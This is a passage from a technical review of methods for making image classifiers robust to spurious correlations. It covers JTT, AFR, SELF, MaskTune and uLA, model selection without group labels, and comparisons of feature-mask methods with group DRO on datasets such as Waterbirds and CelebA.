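Suppose the photographs of waterbirds, on both land and water backgrounds, also carried an agency's watermark. The watermark would predict the class in every group, so balancing the groups would not discourage the network from using it. An annotator who outlined the bird and marked everything else as irrelevant would exclude the watermark even without noticing it, as long as it did not overlap the bird. To address the watermark with group labels, someone would have to discover it, label it, and find photographs of waterbirds without it.

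Each additional shortcut also multiplies the number of groups. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues added irrelevant attributes, so that one class label and five yes-or-no attributes gave 64 groups. CelebA is large enough for that, but on Waterbirds even one more attribute would split the 56 waterbirds on land into two groups.

Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions, but not against changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. The paper extends group DRO to cover such changes and reports better results on the shifted data.

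Refitting the last layer also leaves the shortcut in the network's features. In one ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues could still predict the background from the features with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. The new last layer gives the background little weight, but another classifier later fitted on the same features could rely on it again. Mask penalties on the input or hidden activations act earlier, before the shortcut reaches those features. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest combining group labels with segmentation masks that indicate which features the last layer should use.

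## Finding the minority examples without group labels

A network that relies on the background classifies most waterbirds on water correctly but misclassifies many on land. Its mistakes should therefore include many minority examples, and finding those mistakes requires only the class labels.

### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues built Just Train Twice (JTT) on this idea:

1. Train a network by ERM for T passes through the data.
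2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
3. Train a new network, counting every example in E λ times and all others once.

The new network minimises the following loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples belong to the minority, and the first network misclassifies 40 of these and 20 others. With λ = 20, the minority's weight is 40 × 20 + 10 = 810, and everything else weighs 20 × 20 + 930 = 1,330. The minority's share of the total weight has risen from 5% to 38%. In general, if the first network misclassifies r of the m minority examples and w of the others, the share among n examples is:

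$$\frac{\lambda r + (m-r)}{n+(\lambda-1)(r+w)}$$

The table shows how this share depends on the first network's mistakes, with λ = 20 throughout.

| First network | Minority errors r | Other errors w | Minority share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits everything | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| As above | 40 | 20 | 38% |
| Has learned most of the minority | 10 | 20 | 15% |
| Has learned too little of the majority | 40 | 400 | 9% |
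| As above, plus 100 mislabelled majority examples | 40 | 120 | 20% |

In the last row, the mislabelled examples take up half of the total weight, so the second network mostly learns wrong labels. Raising λ doesn't help much, because the minority's share of the weight can never exceed its share of the error set, which is 25% here. JTT also can't tell mislabelled examples from minority ones. If someone has labelled a waterbird on water "landbird", the first network will call it a waterbird, which is the same mistake it makes on a real landbird on water.

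The length of the first training run therefore matters. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that JTT stops being useful once the first network is highly accurate, because too few errors remain to learn from. Liu and colleagues prevent this by stopping early and regularising strongly. They tuned the settings using group labels on the validation set, choosing 60 passes at a very low learning rate and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, and one pass and λ = 50 for CelebA. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 passes and fell when it was much shorter or longer.

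### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues later used the true group labels to check which images JTT had found. The counts and weights below are calculated from their rounded rates for Waterbirds.

| Group | Share of the training set | Images in the error set | Share of the weight in JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | about 49 of 56 | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | about 70 of 184 | 23% |
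| Waterbird on water | 22% | about 140 of 1,057 | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | about 4 of 3,498 | 13% |

JTT's error set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land, but more than half of the set is waterbirds on water. The background in those images matches the class, though the class is rare.

These apparent false alarms are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used the true group labels to give extra weight to only the two minority groups, accuracy was just 75.9%. Part of JTT's success evidently comes from balancing the classes. The choice of images within a group hardly matters, since replacing each one with a random member of the same group gave 86%.

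On CelebA, the error set contained 95% of the blond men, but they made up only 9% of the set, and most of the rest were blond women. With λ = 50, blond men have about 8% of the total weight and blond women about 64%, so JTT comes much closer to balancing hair colour than to balancing the groups.

Updating the error set as the second network improved lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1% when done every 10 passes and 72.1% when done every 20, although updating it every 50 passes gave 88.6%. An older method, CVaR DRO, selects the fraction of examples with the highest current loss at every step and minimises their average loss. It reached 75.9%, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples it upweighted, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. Group DRO also changes its weights at every step, but its labels keep the groups fixed.

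### Looking for errors in held-out images

A fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on its training images but still makes them on new ones. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use this to avoid early stopping. Their method, AFR, trains a network by ordinary ERM on 80% of the training set and then refits only the last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out image i gets this weight:

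$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

Here p̂ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, β is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class, and γ controls how much extra weight poorly predicted examples get. The earlier logistic classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.98 on a majority example and 0.12 on a minority example. With γ = 4.4, the minority example would weigh 44 times as much as the majority example, before adjusting for class size.

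On Waterbirds, this value of γ gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. The exact value matters little on this dataset. Worst-group accuracy was close to its best at γ = 6 and declined only slightly up to γ = 30, because the same few badly predicted images then hold nearly all the weight. AFR added only 6% to the running time of ERM on average, whereas JTT took about three times as long as ERM.

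With γ = 0, AFR only balances the classes, but this alone can help. LaBonte and colleagues split the training data, trained a network on 95% of it, and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5% with equal numbers from each class. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data. They tuned nothing, so the procedure needs no group labels, even for choosing the model. The procedure lowered accuracy on the text task MultiNLI, probably because the network needed all the data for that task.

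LaBonte and colleagues leave open why this works even though both parts of the split contain equally few minority examples. Part of the reason may be that the model memorises the training images, which probably also explains why DFR works better on held-out images.

### What the predictions cannot reveal

AFR reached 82.0% on CelebA, only slightly more than JTT. When Qiu and colleagues used the true group labels to give all four groups equal weight, the same last layer reached 86%. They then trained a neural network to choose weights that would balance the groups, using only the ERM network's predictions and the true classes, but it could not balance them either.

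The sizes of the groups help explain this. At the test accuracies Liu and colleagues report, ERM would misclassify 11% of the blond women and 53% of the blond men, or about 2,500 women and 730 men in a set with the training proportions. These women and men have the same class and the same wrong prediction, so a rule that upweights the men also upweights more than three times as many women. The degree of confidence could still separate them in principle, but the difference was too small for the neural network to use, even though it had access to the confidence.

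Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) uses the first network's predictions differently. It trains the second network to give similar features to images that share a class but received different predictions, and dissimilar features to images of different classes that received the same prediction. The features of a misclassified blond man thus become more like those of correctly classified blond women. Qiu and colleagues list CnC at 88.8% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO, and suggest that the limits of reweighting may explain CnC's lead over JTT and AFR. CnC took more than six times as long to train as ERM.

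### Images on which two models disagree

In selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), LaBonte and colleagues compare a network with another network instead of with the labels. They keep a copy of the ERM network from early in training, run it and the fully trained network on held-out images, and pick the images on which the predicted probabilities differ most. They then fine-tune the last layer on these images, with the classes balanced.

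Two models that weigh the shortcut and the core feature differently will usually still give the same answer when the features agree. When the features conflict, the answer depends on the weighting, so the models' disagreements should mostly fall in the minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues prove this for two versions of a simple linear model, regardless of which version relies more on the shortcut.

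The selection also ignores the labels, so a mislabelled majority image is no more likely to be picked than a correctly labelled one. LaBonte and colleagues point out that picking misclassified images, by contrast, selects the hardest or noisiest examples. SELF needs class labels only for the images it picks, as few as 20 in some cases.

It is less certain how much the disagreements contribute. On CelebA, SELF reached 83.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced last-layer retraining on the whole held-out set. But fine-tuning on randomly selected examples gave 80.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. Much of the gain may therefore come from fine-tuning the layer on a small set rather than refitting it completely. Selecting by disagreement gave far more consistent results, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

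The Waterbirds results cannot settle whether SELF finds minority examples without group labels, because LaBonte and colleagues drew their held-out images from the dataset's balanced validation set. Random selection from that set reached 91.1%, compared with 93.0% for SELF.

### Hiding what the first model used

MaskTune masks parts of the training images instead of reweighting them. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues train a network by ERM and compute a heatmap for each training image of how much each region contributed to the prediction. They black out the pixels whose heatmap values are more than two standard deviations above the mean for that image, then train the network for one more pass on the masked images. Because the most important region is hidden, the network has to use other features to predict the class.

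For the logistic classifier with weights of 1 on the core feature and 3 on the shortcut, MaskTune's masking sets the shortcut to zero in every training example. The shortcut's weight then has no effect on the loss and stays at 3, while the core weight grows because only the core feature now predicts the class. Once the core weight exceeds 3, the classifier classifies the minority examples correctly. MaskTune therefore adds reliance on the core feature without necessarily removing reliance on the shortcut.

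If ERM had instead produced weights of 3 and 1, the mask would hide the core feature and the extra pass would strengthen the shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method hides whatever the network learned first, whether or not it is relevant to the task, and that some of the newly learned features may be spurious. They limit the extra training to one pass at a low learning rate because further training made the network forget useful features it had already learned.

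They also prove that a network that fits the masked images perfectly must be at least as complex as the original one. This follows almost immediately from their assumption that ordinary training finds the simplest network that fits the data. The proof does not show that any added complexity is used to learn the core feature.

MaskTune reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on CelebA, although gender has no single location that a mask could cover. On a set of ImageNet photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds, it raised accuracy from 75.6% to 78.6%, but it lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 0.7 points. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect it to fail when the shortcut is a slight change to every pixel, such as a faint tint from a particular camera. Masking part of such an image leaves the tint everywhere else.

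### Searching the hidden features

Images with the same shortcut often have similar features in a trained network, so clustering those features can recover approximate groups. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), GEORGE clusters the features of an ERM network and runs group DRO with the clusters as group labels. ExMap (2024) instead clusters explanation heatmaps, which groups images where the network relied on similar regions. Heatmaps should work best when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image.

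Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say the number of clusters is hard to choose. Too few can hide a small group inside a large one, and too many can lower overall accuracy. The choice matters most for groups like the 56 waterbirds on land, which clustering could easily merge with the other waterbirds.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses such clusters to prune a network to a subnetwork in which images with the same shortcut no longer lie close together. The method requires no group labels for training or validation, and the paper reports higher worst-group accuracy than other annotation-free approaches.

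Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, search for the shortcut's direction rather than for groups of images. They collect held-out images that the network assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on water, for example, may both be labelled "waterbird" by the network. Whatever these images share that produces the prediction is a candidate for the shortcut. To find it, Zheng and colleagues learn a matrix A whose K columns span a small part of the feature space, and project each image's features v onto it:

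$$s = A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}v$$

They adjust A until the existing last layer makes the same predictions from s as from v, with a penalty that keeps s close to v. In the logistic example, a waterbird on water has features (1, 1) and a landbird on water has features (−1, 1). The weights of 1 and 3 give them scores of 4 and 2, so the model classifies both as waterbirds. Projecting them onto the shortcut's axis gives both a score of 3, which preserves the predictions. Projecting them onto the core axis gives scores of 1 and −1, which changes the second prediction to landbird.

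Zheng and colleagues then refit the last layer by minimising the ratio of two losses:

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{shortcut}}}$$

The numerator is the loss on the full features, and the denominator is the loss on the projected features alone. A good layer should predict well from the full features and badly from the shortcut alone. But a layer that uses the shortcut in reverse would also have a high loss in the denominator, so the numerator has to prevent this.

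Like P-ClArC, the method projects onto a direction, but it finds that direction from the network's errors instead of from images that people have labelled. It uses held-out images, as AFR does, and prioritizes those on which the network is confident. A confident error can still have causes other than a spurious feature. If a landbird really does look like a duck, the feature it shares with the waterbirds may be part of the core feature.

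### Published scores

The table gives worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50. The scores for CnC and AFR come from Qiu and colleagues, and those for SELF and class-balanced retraining from LaBonte and colleagues. None of the methods uses group labels to fit the network's weights.

| Method | Group labels used to choose the model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
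| CnC | Yes | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| AFR | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| SELF, by disagreement | Yes | 93.0%, balanced held-out images | 83.9% |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | No | 92.6%, balanced held-out images | 73.7% |
| MaskTune | No | 86.4%, corrected images | 78.0% |

Only the first three Waterbirds scores are comparable. Like DFR, SELF and class-balanced retraining benefit from training on the balanced validation images, and MaskTune's score comes from the cleaned version of the data, on which ERM also does better. CelebA allows a fairer comparison, and MaskTune comes within about three points of JTT there without using any group labels.

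### When the network learns the shortcut late

Methods that infer groups from a network early in training rely on it learning the shortcut well before the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why there is often a period when this inference works. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the gradient for the core feature weakens because the shortcut already explains most of the labels. For a while, the network's errors then fall mainly on examples that contradict the shortcut.

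Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested what happens when the shortcut takes longer to learn. Their benchmark, SpuCo, compares eight methods on five image datasets and involved training more than 5,000 models. For this test they built SpuCoSun, in which a network has to recognise four types of scene, such as residential or recreational. They used an image generator to add an object to each scene. In 98.5% of the training images of each class, the object came from the category paired with that class, such as fruit and vegetables for residential scenes.

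In the fast version, each category contained one kind of object, so every piece of fruit was a watermelon. In the slow version, each category contained three kinds, which made it harder to learn. The versions were otherwise identical, and in both the network still learned the objects sooner than the scenes. The table gives worst-group accuracy. SPARE, the method from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, separates the groups in the first few passes through the data. EIIL infers groups from the errors of an ERM network and then trains a model to behave consistently across those groups.

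| Method | Group labels used in training | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | None | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | None | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | None | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Training set | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Group balancing | Training set | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow shortcut harmed ERM less but was harder for JTT and SPARE to correct. On average, the three methods that infer groups did as well as the two that are given the groups when the shortcut was fast, but were about six points behind when it was slow.

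Joshi and colleagues trace this to the inferred groups. While the network is still learning a slow shortcut, it already starts to use the scene itself, so it classifies some minority images correctly. They found that the methods then assigned a larger fraction of the minority images to the majority. In the 1,000-image example, this corresponds to finding 10 minority examples instead of 40, which cuts the minority's share of the weight from 38% to 15%. Training for longer would not bring back the missing errors, because the network would learn more of the core feature and memorise more of the exceptions. Stopping sooner would add errors on majority images that the network has not learned yet.

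Joshi and colleagues' word "struggle" describes these results better than "fail" would. With the slow shortcut, JTT still improved on ERM by more than 26 points, and EIIL did no worse than it did with the fast one. Joshi and colleagues place EIIL far behind the methods that use group labels, but its 65.9% is about the same as group DRO's 65.5%.

More accurate group inference could close part of the gap with methods that use true group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) argues that methods using inferred labels trail because earlier work neglected the accuracy of those labels. In the SpuCo runs on Waterbirds and CelebA, SPARE reached 91.6% and 86.5%, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT. ERM, tuned for worst-group accuracy, reached 80.1% and 78.7% in the same runs, only about three points below JTT on each dataset.

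Finding the minority may not be enough when a dataset has more classes. On the four-class datasets, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy. Joshi and colleagues infer that the choice of which minority images to upweight matters in this setting, because a few unrepresentative ones can lead the network to learn a poor version of the core feature. Liu and colleagues found no such effect when they swapped images within groups on Waterbirds, but telling two kinds of bird apart is an easier task. The datasets also differ in ways other than the number of classes, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible.

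## The group labels used to choose the model

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains its networks without group labels but uses them to choose how long to train the first network, how much to upweight the examples that network misclassifies, and how strong to make the weight penalty. Liu and colleagues trained models with different settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels to compute.

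Choosing the version with the highest average validation accuracy requires only class labels, but it can favor a model that relies on the shortcut, because the shortcut works on most of the validation images. About 1% of the people in CelebA are blond men, so 30 more points of accuracy on them raise the average by only 0.3 points, and losing half a point on everyone else more than cancels the gain. Liu and colleagues' best JTT network had an average accuracy of 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 95.6% for ERM, so a developer who chose by average accuracy would have discarded it.

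### Tuning on average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tried this with three methods that train without group labels: JTT and CVaR DRO, both described in the previous section, and Learning from Failure (LfF). LfF trains two networks at the same time. The first focuses on easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

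| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, all three methods did worse than ERM, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair because Liu and colleagues used group labels to tune ERM for worst-group accuracy. But since ERM was also tuned with these labels, they alone can't explain JTT's success.

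Tuning on average accuracy typically led to a weaker weight penalty and longer training, both of which make it easier for a network to memorise its minority examples. JTT with an upweighting factor of 1 is ERM, so a search that includes this value should do at least as well as ERM, but only on the measure that the search uses.

### Choosing by the worst class

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose choosing the model without group labels, by its accuracy on the class it handles worst.

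$$\min_y\; P\big(f(x)=y \mid y\big)$$

They trained more than 10,000 models, covering 20 algorithms and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they tested several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that always picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs.

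| Stop at the highest | CelebA | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

The rule works on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the worst class, blond people. By the test accuracies Liu and colleagues report, ERM correctly classifies about 87% of blond people and 97% of the others. Raising the lower accuracy means predicting "blond" more often, which also helps blond men. But men make up only 6% of the blond people, so the class accuracy depends little on theirs. Gaining 20 percentage points on blond men and losing 2 on blond women would lower the class accuracy from 86.7% to 86.0%, and the rule would reject the change.

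The average loss of 1.8 points is limited evidence that the rule works against spurious correlations, because Yang and colleagues classify only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MetaShift, as having one. The others mainly have rare classes or rare attributes. On MetaShift, which has no marked class imbalance, the rule did only 0.4 points better than choosing by average accuracy. On CelebA its advantage was much larger, but it still lost 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3.

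JTT does not do well under this rule either. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy to choose both the settings and the stopping point, JTT reached 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. These JTT results are far below the 86.7% and 81.1% it reached with group labels, though Yang and colleagues tried only 16 random settings per method and may have missed good ones.

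The rule also benefits from the balanced validation set in Waterbirds, which a developer would not normally have. Because of that balance, accuracy on the waterbird class is the plain average of the accuracies on its two groups.

Even with perfect group labels, choosing a model by worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A hospital that chose its network this way could get more false alarms.

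### Inferring the validation groups

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, replace the missing group labels with the predictions of a deliberately simple classifier. Their method, uLA, works as follows:

1. Pretrain a network by self-supervised learning, which uses the images without their class labels, for example by training the network to match two altered copies of the same photograph.
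2. Freeze this network and fit a linear classifier on its features. The predictions of this biased classifier stand in for the shortcut's value.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained network to predict the class, with a correction for what the biased prediction already indicates about it.
4. Sort the validation images by class and biased prediction, and keep the version that does best across these inferred groups.

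The correction in step 3 changes the score h of each class y during training, where b is the biased prediction and η controls the strength:

$$h(x)_y + \eta\,\log \hat p(y\mid b)$$

Suppose the biased classifier relies on the background, and 95% of the images it calls "waterbird" really show one. With η = 1, the correction adds −0.05 to the waterbird score and −3.00 to the landbird score of those images. The network therefore classifies a landbird on water correctly only if its own landbird score exceeds its waterbird score by more than 2.9. The correction already accounts for the background, so the network gains little by learning it. The correction is not applied at test time.

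For the choice in step 4, let S be the set of validation images with class y and biased prediction b, and K the number of classes. The criterion is the average accuracy over these sets:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b}\frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,b}}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues used the lowest accuracy among the sets instead of the average. They found the lowest accuracy more suitable when there are few classes.

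The biased classifier has to be bad at recognising minority images. If it were always right, b would equal y for every image, the minority sets would be empty, and the criterion could only measure ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier on fixed features cannot easily memorise the minority images. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked this on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the shortcut was the type of image corruption. The criterion's correlation with group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with their biased classifier and 0.69 with a network trained end to end on the class labels. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the advantage is likely but not certain.

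uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, without group labels at any stage. This is about the same as JTT with group-labelled tuning on Waterbirds and five points better on CelebA, although the CelebA result varied by 3.7 points between runs. An earlier scheme by Bardenhagen and colleagues, which infers the groups from a network stopped early, reached 78.5% and 78.9%. The best comparable method that used group labels for tuning reached 90.5% and 88.1%.

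The same comparison lists ERM among the methods without group labels, at 72.6% and 47.2%. These figures come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM with group labels, so an ERM model chosen without group labels might do worse.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

uLA assumes that a simple classifier will rely on the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that a method which sees only inputs and class labels always needs some assumption of this kind. They consider data pooled from several environments, such as scans from different hospitals. The core feature predicts the label equally well in every environment, while the shortcut's reliability varies.

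Their example has a label and two features, each equal to 0 or 1, and two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label under two possible explanations of the same data.

| | Feature 1 is core | Feature 2 is core |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| Feature 1, second environment | 75% | 70% |
| Feature 2, first environment | 80% | 85% |
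| Feature 2, second environment | 90% | 85% |

After pooling, feature 1 agrees with the label in 75% of the examples and feature 2 in 85%, whichever explanation is true. The two agreements are independent, so both features agree with the label in 63.75% of the examples. Every other combination of agreement and disagreement also has the same frequency under both explanations. If the environment of each example is unknown, no amount of data can show which feature is the shortcut.

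The theorem extends this to a broad class of data. For any set of core and shortcut features, another set produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. The theorem applies to choosing a model as well as training one, because a criterion computed only from validation images and their classes gives a model the same score under either set, although the model may fail under one of them.

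Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. In one dataset, shape was the core feature and colour the shortcut, and in the other the roles were reversed. In the test sets, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL infers the environments from an ERM model's errors, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) receives the true environments.

| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
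|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeded on the first dataset because ERM relied on the shortcut there. On the second dataset, ERM relied on the core feature, and EIIL trained the network to avoid that feature.

Like EIIL, JTT and LfF assume that the first model relies mainly on the shortcut. MaskTune assumes that the image region an ordinary network used most contains the shortcut. Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy assumes that improving the worst class also improves the worst group. These assumptions are often reasonable, since backgrounds and colours tend to be easy to learn, but a developer cannot check them using only the images and class labels.

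Lin and colleagues' own method uses additional information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of a recording. It searches for the division into environments that makes the best classifier for the current features vary most between them, then penalises features whose best classifier varies. This takes less work than labelling groups by hand, but the extra information must be related to how the shortcut varies, so the date of a scan doesn't help if the hospital used the same marker throughout.

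### Choosing the strength of a mask penalty

Feature masks resolve the ambiguity for the pixels they cover, because an annotator has marked which ones are irrelevant to the task. But the developer still has to choose the penalty strength, and choosing it by ordinary validation accuracy favours networks that use the shortcut.

Ross and colleagues matched the penalty to the classification loss, a rule that needs no group labels. Zhang and colleagues used validation X-rays with reassigned tags, so their scores depend on unbiased validation data as well as on masks.

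Delzer and Bender used group labels to tune RR-ClArC, which penalises a shortcut's direction in a hidden layer. They chose the penalty strength, the layer and the length of fine-tuning by average group accuracy on the validation set. Dreyer and colleagues, who introduced RR-ClArC, had fine-tuned for a fixed ten epochs. For counterfactual knowledge distillation, Delzer and Bender instead used feedback accuracy, which needs no group labels.

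Masks could replace group labels for choosing the model if the annotator also marked some validation images. A developer could then choose the penalty strength by accuracy on images whose marked region is scrambled, as in the tests of Shao and colleagues. But scrambled pixels look unnatural, so a low score could also mean that the network handles unnatural images poorly. Replacing the region with the same region from another photograph would reduce this problem, at least for a small tag or plaster.

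### Validation groups with two images

Group labels on the validation set help only if the minority groups contain enough images. Delzer and Bender deliberately used small datasets. Most had only two validation images in each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Suppose one network classifies 70% of all minority images correctly and another 40%, and their errors are independent. If they are tested on two of these images, the better network scores higher only 56% of the time. They tie 31% of the time, and the worse network scores higher about one time in eight. Searching over many settings makes this problem worse. If 50 networks each classify half of all minority images correctly, about a dozen of them will score 100% on two images by luck.

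Averaging the group accuracies doesn't solve the problem, because each group counts equally however few images it has. In a validation set of 200 images with groups of 98, 98, 2 and 2, misclassifying one minority image lowers the average by 12.5 points, while misclassifying one majority image lowers it by about 0.26.

The result can be very misleading. One of Delzer and Bender's uncorrected networks, trained on tissue slides, misclassified only two of the 200 validation images, but they were the only two from one minority group. It classified both images from the other minority group correctly, so its group accuracies averaged 75.0%. On the much larger test set, they averaged 55.3%.

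The table gives the sampling error for a network whose true accuracy on a group is 80%. The second row refers to an experiment in which Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on 5% of the Waterbirds validation set. The group sizes in the second and third rows are estimates.

| Validation data | Images in the smallest group | Change from one image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delzer and Bender, most datasets | 2 | 50 points | 28 points |
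| Waterbirds, one twentieth | about 7 | 14 points | 15 points |
| Waterbirds, training proportions | about 14 | 7 points | 11 points |
| Waterbirds, as published | 133 | 0.8 points | 3.5 points |
| CelebA, as published | 182 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

With a twentieth of the Waterbirds set, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%, still above the 62.5% it reached when tuned on average accuracy.

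Delzer and Bender also found that replacing the true group labels with less accurate ones, obtained by clustering heatmaps, sometimes improved the result. Group DRO rose from 61.3% to 64.2% on one version of their artificial images of squares. They attribute such reversals to the two-image validation groups. That cannot fully explain them, because P-ClArC also improved with the less accurate labels on the follicle images, where the smallest validation group should contain about a dozen images. However, that gain of 1.7 points may be noise, since the follicle test set has only about 150 images.

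## Experiments that compare the methods on the same data

Most scores for feature masks and group labels come from separate papers, so a difference in scores may reflect the network or the tuning rather than the annotation. Two studies partly avoid this problem by training several kinds of method on the same images. Heo and colleagues compared group DRO to seven methods that use masks. Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and last-layer retraining to methods that constrain a hidden layer or add altered images.

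One method can beat another on the same images because its labels contain more information, because it uses the same labels better, or because it has more minority examples to learn from. A mask, for example, gives extra information by showing where a plaster is. Only an advantage that comes from this information would justify paying people to draw masks.

### Feature masks and group DRO

Heo and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on ISIC, photographs of plant leaves and their harder version of Decoy-MNIST, and ran every method three times. Their Decoy-MNIST images contain a digit and a decoy side by side, in random order. In the training images, the decoy's colour matches the digit. In the validation and test images, it matches a different, randomly chosen digit, so a network that uses the decoy will be wrong.

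In the plant task, a network has to tell healthy leaves from leaves with a spot disease, and the shortcut is in the nutrient gel behind the leaf. The masks cover this background. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they tested on ordinary images with the background replaced by a single average colour.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation across runs. CDEP penalises the contribution of the masked region. Avg-Ex, PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex train on changes to the masked pixels.

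| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 ± 0.1 | 58.0 ± 4.6 | 58.5 ± 10.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| CDEP | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 54.2 ± 24.7 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
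| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

On ISIC, the best combination beat ERM by 11.6 points, far more than either result varied between runs. The combination's 9-point lead over group DRO is less certain, because group DRO's score had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across three runs, which gives its average a standard error of about 6 points.

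Heo and colleagues concede that the richer labels make the comparison unfair to group DRO, and the tuning was probably unfair to it too. They chose a learning rate and weight penalty that suited ERM and, unless they say otherwise, used the same values for the other methods. They also tried four strengths of weight penalty for the gradient penalty method but mention no such search for group DRO, although Sagawa and colleagues had shown that group DRO depends on a strong weight penalty.

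The paper also doesn't say which groups were used to train group DRO. It uses the classes as groups when evaluating the methods on Decoy-MNIST and the plants, so there are ten groups of digits and two of leaves. If group DRO was trained on the same groups, it received no information beyond the class labels.

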